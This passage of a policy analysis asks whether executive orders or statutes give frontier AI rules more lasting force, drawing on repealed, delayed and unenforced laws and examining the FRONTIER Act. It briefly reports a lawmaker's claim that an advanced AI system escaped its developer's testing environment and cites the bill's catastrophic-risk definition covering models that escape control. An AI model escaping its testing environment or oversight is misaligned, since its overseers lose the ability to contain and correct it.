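| Challenging a decision | A way to appeal | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
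| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

Commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) describes the old law as gutted. But Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the replacement covers more financial and healthcare companies and stops businesses from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination. Mondaq expects companies to keep assessing their systems to protect themselves in court. That is plausible for a large bank, but a smaller company may decide that a notice on its website is enough. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

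The task force had started work months before xAI sued, though the lawsuit probably made lawmakers act faster and more willing to compromise. The reversal happened without a change of party. Polis signed both laws, and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both. Rodriguez told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Studies of repeal focus on the risk to a law when its opponents take power, but in Colorado the law's own supporters changed their minds.

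### Europe postponed its rules six days before the deadline

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with duties starting at different times. Its rules for high-risk systems, which had influenced Colorado's, were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement. Companies were to show compliance partly by following technical standards, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

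The European Parliament and national ministers adopted the delay in June 2026, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before companies would have had to comply. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

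Companies that had prepared on time spent money up to 16 months earlier than they needed to, while those that had ignored the deadline lost nothing. Businesses will remember this when the next deadline approaches. A delay also gives opponents more time to seek another, as happened with the US tax on expensive health plans.

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in some ways. It added new prohibitions, which AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists as starting on 2 December 2026, and it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. The postponed duties, by contrast, fell on thousands of ordinary businesses, which is some evidence that a law aimed at a few large developers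 is easier to keep on schedule.

### The TikTok law went unenforced for a year

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The House approved the package containing the law by 360 to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place.

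TikTok sued, and on 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The app stopped working in the United States the next evening. On 20 January, hours into his new term, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He had made no certification. He extended the pause with four more orders that year.

Apple and Google had good reason to hesitate, because the law set a penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who could get TikTok through their stores. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. The companies restored the app in February 2025, after the attorney general wrote to assure them that they had broken no law. In its letters, the Justice Department claimed to give up any future case against them permanently, rather than just delay enforcement.

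Nobody was in a good position to stop the government from leaving the TikTok law unenforced. Only the attorney general could bring a case under it. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and it is hard to find a person or company injured by the lack of enforcement. Congress could have objected, but it had little desire to shut down an app that so many voters used.

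On 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the law's deadline, ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture with investors including Oracle. It kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. Critics doubt that the deal ended ByteDance's influence, because the venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. But ByteDance would probably not have made the deal without the law, which gave Trump a threat to bargain with.

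A president could treat a frontier AI law the same way and draw less attention, because no app would disappear and come back. If developers had to submit audit reports, the attorney general could tell them privately that the government would not sue over a missing report. The state enforcement that Obernolte and Trahan propose would partly protect against this.

### Treasury exempted almost everyone from the Corporate Transparency Act

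The Corporate Transparency Act requires companies to tell the Treasury Department who really owns them, to stop criminals from hiding money behind anonymous firms. It began with strong support in Congress, which included it in the annual defense bill and overrode Trump's veto of that bill on 1 January 2021.

The Treasury took until September 2022 to write the main reporting rule and began collecting reports in January 2024. It expected about 32 million companies to file. Small businesses sued, and court orders in the winter of 2024–25 blocked the deadline, revived it and blocked it again. By late February 2025 the government could enforce the law, and it set a new deadline of 21 March.

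On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American citizens or companies formed in the United States. On 21 March it issued an interim final rule that narrowed the definition of a reporting company to foreign companies registered to do business in the country. That removed more than 99% of the companies the law had covered. Millions had already filed, some after paying a lawyer or accountant to help.

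The Treasury relied on a provision of the Act that lets the Treasury secretary, with the agreement of the attorney general and the homeland security secretary, exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement or national security. Congress presumably wanted to let officials exempt a few kinds of harmless company, not almost every company, but the wording sets no explicit limit on how large a class can be.

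People who want frontier AI law to keep up with the technology usually suggest that Congress let an agency set the thresholds. The Corporate Transparency Act shows the risk of doing that carelessly. If a statute covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the commerce secretary adjust the number, a hostile secretary could raise it to 10^30, and the law would remain in force but cover no developers. Congress could prevent this by requiring that the threshold always cover, for example, the five most capable American developers, or by letting the agency add companies freely but remove them only after a finding that a court could review.

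### Laws that Congress forgot to renew

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began requiring chemical plants that terrorists might target to assess their weaknesses and adopt security plans. The program's legal authority had an expiry date, which Congress had extended several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension without a recorded vote, which any senator can prevent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The authority expired on 28 July 2023.

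When the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program expired in July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security immediately lost the power to inspect the roughly 3,200 facilities it covered, require security plans from them or check their workers' names against the terrorist watch list. The chemical industry's main trade association wanted the program back, but Congress had still not revived it two years later. The program had strong support and little opposition, but renewing it was never urgent enough to get time on the Senate floor.

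The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law closer to AI, protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It expired on 30 September 2025, the same day as most of the Defense Production Act, and Congress revived both in November. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft AI bill that would extend the sharing law until 2035. Sunset clauses are useful for dropping early mistakes, but the chemical program suggests they can also end good laws. A clause that forced a vote on renewal, or kept the old rules in force until Congress voted, would reduce that risk.

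### The state frontier laws

The only American statutes that directly impose safety duties on frontier developers are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
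|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | The same |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Who gets the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
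| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and protects employees who warn about serious dangers. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though legislators would have to approve any change.

New York's law has already changed a lot. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators softened it afterwards. In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the ban, replaced much of the text with terms close to California's, and moved the start to 1 January 2027, the date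 AI Law Tracker gives.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of large models. An audit costs a developer more than publishing a plan, so developers have more reason to fight this law and auditors have more reason to defend it.

California's SB 53 is the best established of these laws, but it has been in force for only eleven months. The pressure to change it has come at least partly from those who want to add to it, including OpenAI. It affects far fewer companies than Colorado's law did, and the large ones published safety plans before they had to. Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 may have survived because it requires so little. If so, its survival is weak evidence that a stricter law would last.

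Trump cannot suspend these state laws as he did the TikTok law, because state officials enforce them. A state attorney general could still ignore violations, and it is too early to know how energetically California's attorney general will pursue them.

### Why a president cannot cancel a state law by order

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Federal law includes the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that agencies issue under authority from Congress. An executive order only directs federal officials, so it cannot displace a state law by itself, as Steptoe explains.

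In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated a treaty by not telling arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to the decision, and Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Bush was acting on a treaty obligation and a foreign policy interest, but Congress had not made the international ruling binding in American courts, and the president could not do so alone. Trump's position on state AI laws is weaker, because they mostly concern safety and consumer protection, which states have long regulated.

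Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to get others, including federal judges, Congress and the states themselves, to remove state AI laws. Mondaq notes that the order organizes the executive branch and sets priorities for lawsuits, and LawAI points out that it does not claim to override any state law.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The count exaggerates their opposition, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the idea, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. But the vote showed that the moratorium had no majority even in a Republican Senate.

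Five months later, Trump returned to broadband money in the executive order, directing the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A state that lost money could argue that only Congress can attach such a condition, and that Congress had just declined to. Under Justice Jackson's framework, acting after Congress declined puts the president close to his weakest position.

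The order's AI Litigation Task Force still has to show in court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed another xAI lawsuit, against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the judge had not yet decided whether to block the ban. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that, by late November, neither the Justice Department's campaign nor the Federal Trade Commission's had produced a court ruling on whether a state AI law was valid.

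The arguments against Colorado and Minnesota are harder to apply to the frontier laws, because California does not require developers to prevent racial disparities or change their models' outputs. Opponents could argue that making a company publish a safety plan is compelled speech, or that one state is burdening a national market. Either argument could succeed, but governments often make companies disclose facts about safety, and the Supreme Court has recently been reluctant to strike down state laws just because they affect business elsewhere.

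In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement. The agency would use the ban against companies that secretly distort their models' answers to serve a goal that users did not ask for (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC (2026) also says that a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026).

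The legal test for implied conflict is a bigger problem for the FTC's theory than its choice of example. Courts find such a conflict when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The International Center for Law & Economics told the commission that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with both. Its skepticism carries more weight than a privacy group's because it wants Congress to override state AI laws. Even a final version would be guidance, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes would not create new legal obligations. It also would not require a court to throw out a state law.

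Federal pressure can weaken state laws without a court victory. A state facing a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money may decide that its law is not worth defending, and Colorado accepted a weaker law before any judge had ruled on the original. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to assume that states would keep enforcing their laws. The advice was sound, since California's duties began three weeks after Trump signed the order. A federal statute could end state duties much more reliably than executive pressure, and the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would displace some of them.

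### How much effort each reversal took

Trump ended Executive Order 14110 with one signature on his first day in office. Weakening the statutes took anywhere from slightly less effort to much more.

| Measure | What it took to weaken it | Time from first formal step |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | One signature | Same day |
| Colorado AI Act | Majorities in both chambers and the governor's signature | 13 days, after two years of argument |
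| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | A Commission proposal, then votes by Parliament and ministers | About eight months |
| TikTok law | One signature, then four more to keep it suspended | Same day |
| Corporate Transparency Act | An announcement and an interim final rule | About three weeks |
| Chemical plant security | One senator's objection | Two days |

When legislators rewrote or delayed a statute, they had to win majorities in public, and opponents had a chance to bargain. Colorado kept some consumer protections, and the EU added some. When the executive acted alone, it needed no votes and made no concessions. The statutes weakened most were those that left enforcement or exemptions entirely to officials who answer to the president.

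Even so, the TikTok law and the Corporate Transparency Act kept more legal force than Biden's order did. After January 2025 an AI developer had no duty to report and no reason to worry that a later president would punish it for not reporting. Apple and Google had to consider that a future attorney general might dispute the letters they had received. The Treasury could require American companies to report their owners again by changing one definition in its own rule, because Congress never repealed the underlying duty.

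## Speed against survival: comparing the two routes

A frontier AI statute would probably be harder to undo than an executive rule, but Congress has to pass it first. People who want a lasting law and people who would use existing powers therefore disagree partly about how likely Congress is to act, how long it would take, and how soon a new president would cancel an executive rule. Comparing the two routes using even invented numbers for these estimates helps to show which matters most.

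### An illustrative calculation

One way to compare the routes is to count the years of binding rules that each can be expected to produce over a period of T years. A rule starts after a delay d. Once in force, it faces a constant yearly rate of ending, h, so the chance that it is still in force t years after it starts is e^(−ht). Adding up that chance over the remaining T − d years, and multiplying by the chance p that the government adopts the rule at all, gives:

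p × (1 − e^(−h(T − d))) / h

The table applies this to the eight years from January 2027.

| | Executive rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption (p) | 100% | 40% |
| Delay before it starts (d) | 6 months | 2 years |
| Yearly rate of ending (h) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Expected years in force | 3.0 | 2.2 |

All of the inputs are guesses. A rate of 0.3 means that a rule has a 26% chance of ending within a year and lasts a little over three years on average, which is a generous assumption given that Biden's AI order lasted 15 months. A rate of 0.03 means a yearly risk of about 3%, slightly lower than the 4 to 5% that researchers found for young federal programs. The 100% figure assumes a willing president, but Trump has so far preferred voluntary testing.

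On these numbers the executive rule does better, but the statute would do better if its chance of enactment were above about 54%. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Executive rule | Statute | Chance of enactment at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 54% |
| Look only 4 years ahead | 2.2 years | 0.8 years | The statute cannot catch up |
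| Look 20 years ahead | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 24% |
| Statute's duties start after 4 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years | 79% |
| Statute's rate of ending is 0.05 | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 58% |
| Executive rule's rate of ending is 0.6 | 1.6 years | 2.2 years | 30% |

Over eight years, it matters little how hard the statute is to repeal. Raising its rate of ending from 0.03 to 0.05 shortens its expected time in force by about six weeks. If the concession that raised this rate also increased the chance of enactment from 40% to 50%, the statute would gain nearly five months overall. Over a few years, then, supporters of a statute should worry more about passing it and starting it promptly than about protecting it from repeal.

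Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely Congress is to enact a frontier AI statute. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House, went to committee in July 2026 and was still there according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, according to Crowell & Moring, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. However, Trump signed a law on 3 December that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centers to plan for the cost of their power. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, describes it as a rare case of Trump working with Democrats. The technology industry welcomed that law but may not welcome one that mostly adds duties.

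### What the formula leaves out

Executive rules mostly end when a new president takes office, so their expected life depends on when in a term they start. Suppose a rule has an even chance of ending at each inauguration and never ends in between. If it starts in mid-2027, it has a year and a half before the January 2029 inauguration, an even chance of lasting the next four years, and a one-in-four chance of lasting the two after that. Its expected life is 4.0 years out of the eight from January 2027. If the next president issues the same rule in mid-2029, it has three and a half years before the next inauguration and an even chance of lasting four more, for an expected 5.5 years out of the eight from January 2029. The case for using existing authority is therefore weaker in 2027 than it will be just after the next inauguration.

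Some years also matter more than others. In the first example, 2.2 of the executive rule's 3.0 years fall in the first four years, while 1.4 of the statute's 2.2 years fall in the last four. Someone who expects dangerous models very soon should give the early years the most weight and so prefer the executive rule even more strongly. Someone who expects the danger to grow as models improve should give the later years more weight, but the statute comes out ahead only if those years count more than about 2.3 times as much as the early ones.

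A rule can also be in force without being enforced. If officials applied the statute only half the time, it would be enforced for only 2.7 years even if its enactment were certain, less than the executive rule's 3.0. But non-enforcement can affect executive rules more. The AI Diffusion Rule was in force for about 22 months, and Commerce never enforced it during that time.

The biggest omission in this comparison is that a government can pursue both routes. If the executive rule does not change the odds of a statute, and the two end independently, pursuing both gives about 4.5 years in which at least one is in force. The comparison matters only if taking one route makes the other less likely.

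### Whether executive action makes a statute less likely

An executive rule could reduce the pressure on Congress, because lawmakers can say that someone has already dealt with the problem. Suppose a statute would have a 70% chance of passing if the president did nothing, which is worth 3.8 years under the formula. If an executive rule cut that chance to 50%, the two together would still yield 4.9 years. The executive rule would do net harm only if it cut the chance to below about 23%. Over 20 years, a cut from 70% to about 53% would be enough to cancel the benefit. Displacing a statute should therefore worry people who care about the long run much more than people who care about the next few years.

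Past executive action has helped legislators in at least one way, by giving them a threshold to copy. Biden's 2023 order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. Trump revoked the order, but California and New York have since put the same number into law. The FRONTIER Act also uses it, as did a Utah bill that died this year. Legislators probably found it easier to reuse a figure that companies already knew than to negotiate a new one, although Biden's officials were supposed to replace it regularly.

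The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, is another possible example. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would codify existing programs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's frontier provisions cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The draft came days after Trump's order on voluntary model reviews, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

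That order can't have prompted the draft, though. Roll Call describes the draft as long expected, and the printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. Earlier programs gave the sponsors something to codify, but there is little sign that executive action determined their timing. When the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, one of their co-sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed to an accident in which, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she said one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment".

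Executive action has also provoked legislation meant to restrain it, most clearly on chips. In November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released records of the licenses that the administration had approved for sales to China. Lawmakers then circulated language from four chip bills to add to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, one of these bills, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive also contributed to this push for legislation.

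Annual defense bills are a good vehicle because Congress almost always passes one. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 2 December negotiators were still working on the final text, and party leaders were reportedly considering merging it with a must-pass funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). Government funding runs out on 11 December (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*). As of early December, it is therefore unclear whether any chip limit will become law this year.

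The best evidence that executive action can replace legislation comes from the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on cloud access to chips that Commerce's export control bureau had supported. Congress did not pass it, but in November the bureau claimed power over such access. WilmerHale notes that the bill had some bipartisan support.

But this is weaker evidence that the rule displaced the bill than it appears. The rule can't explain why Congress hadn't passed the bill before the rule existed. Leaders of both parties have kept supporting new chip restrictions since the rule came out, and the updated AI OVERWATCH Act covers the same remote access as the rule. Doubt about Commerce's authority also gives the bill's supporters a new argument, since a court could strike down the rule and a statute would settle the question. However, if the rule survives for a year or two and companies get used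 to it, Congress may well lose interest.

Trump signed his order against state AI laws five months after the Senate voted down a moratorium on them, and in March 2026 the White House went back to Congress to ask for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration still wants a statute because, without one, it has to beat state laws in court one by one.

Presidents can also block legislation directly. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a letter needs no legal authority and leaves nothing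 for a later president to revoke.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the June draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size, and each group of developers would also have the duties of the groups above it in the table.

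| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier: has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and have an outside auditor check it every year |
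| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Have a government-licensed verifier assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The outside auditor checks whether the company is following its own plan, while the outside verifier judges whether the plan and safeguards are good enough for the models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk. Companies that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

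The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An order could stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model, and would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs.

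These orders would expire by default. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point. A company could demand a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

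The bill looks like a response to the June 2026 export directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models. It would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. In June, the duties to put the reasons in writing and send them to Congress within three days would have mattered more than the 45-day limit, which would have changed little because the government lifted most of its restrictions after 18 days.

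A president might still get around this clause, because it covers only actions taken in whole or substantial part on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could describe a directive like June's as an ordinary export control meant to keep a sensitive product away from foreigners, and a court would have to decide what their real reason was. If a court read the clause broadly, however, a president could no longer use export powers to stop a dangerous model, and those powers have so far been the only ones that worked within days.

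### The fight over state laws

The bill originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers. Its sponsors aimed this ban at frontier laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could still protect minors, regulate the people who use AI systems, and apply general laws.

The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, but the July bill set no time limit. The July bill also set no separate start date for preemption, while giving large developers a year to publish their plans and hire an auditor. As a result, for up to a year California would be unable to enforce its law and the main federal duties would not yet apply. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force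 until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

Trahan's summary of 19 November replaces this ban with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not released the full text.

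Floor preemption would let states make up for a weak federal law, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, New York's and California's incident-reporting deadlines are each stricter in some cases. Companies operating nationally would face uncertainty until courts settled the question.

The change may also make the bill harder to pass. Rep. Jay Obernolte, whose office had presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's benefits, has not signed on to the change. Industry badly wants uniformity. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that the question was whether there is "a harmonized national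 approach or not", as Keith reports. Without preemption, companies would get new duties and little in return. The bill might pass a Democratic House without industry support, but it would probably need that support to win Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Drafting choices that mix the two routes

Any realistic frontier AI law would combine a statute with executive discretion. The FRONTIER Act shows how much depends on where the line falls.

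The bill's requirements for plans and annual audits would be fairly safe from a hostile administration, because they are in the statute and start after a year even if officials write no rules. The licensed verifiers are more exposed. If officials don't write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, or license nobody, the largest developers will have no one to hire. Agencies often miss deadlines. The White House budget office issued the AI guidance that Congress required in 2020 about two and a half years late, and suing an agency to make it act can take years.

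Congress can instead attach consequences to delay. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes by fixed dates. If the agency missed the last date, in May 1990, companies could no longer bury the wastes it had not covered. Industry therefore had a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency signed the last of them that month. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, is a much harsher version. It would pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. A milder version for the FRONTIER Act would let ordinary auditors do the verification until licensed verifiers exist.

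The 180-day deadline also affects whether a new Congress and president could cancel the rules under the Congressional Review Act. If the law passes in 2027, officials who meet the deadline will finish well before the look-back window for 2028 opens. If it passes after about mid-February 2028, the deadline will probably fall inside the window, and Congress and the president could cancel the rules in 2029. The duties in the statute would remain, but officials would have to write replacement rules that were not "substantially the same".

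Under the bill, a new under secretary for AI security could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. Officials would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are a reason to lower the computation threshold, but only Congress could do that. The arrangement gives companies some protection against unexpected coverage but does not protect the public against models that fall below the thresholds.

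A hostile administration could use the same power to narrow the law's coverage, as the Treasury did when it exempted almost every company from reporting its owners. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder than the Corporate Transparency Act did, because officials would have to take comments, aim the threshold at the developers that present catastrophic risk, and wait at least 180 days for the change to take effect. A court could consider whether a threshold that covered nobody meets the catastrophic-risk requirement, but only if someone has the right to sue. Congress could reduce both problems by letting officials lower thresholds freely and limiting how far they can raise them.

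State enforcement also has a gap. State attorneys general who sign up could sue over missing assessments and other violations, but for the verification duties, a case by the US attorney general would pause any state case over the same violations. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could probably sue it first and settle cheaply.

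Review clauses and sunset clauses both force officials or legislators to look at a rule again, but only a sunset clause ends the rule if Congress doesn't renew it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year and the thresholds every two years. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. A sunset clause would in practice let developers escape their duties by waiting for the rules to expire.

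So it matters which provisions expire. The June draft put a three-year limit on preemption, which developers want to keep, so they would have had to return to Congress to renew it, and lawmakers could have asked for something in exchange. The draft's critics still thought three years was too long. Utah state lawmaker Doug Fiefia told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who warned in a letter that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court against other state laws.

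Congress could shorten the period, or preempt state frontier laws only while the federal duties were in force and officials were receiving and reviewing the reports. If a president stopped enforcing the federal law, the state laws would apply again, so developers who wanted a single national rule would have a reason to press for federal enforcement. It would be difficult to prove that officials had stopped enforcing the law. A condition based on something easy to check, such as whether the government had licensed any verifiers or published its yearly review, would be harder to dispute than one based on how vigorously it was enforcing the law.
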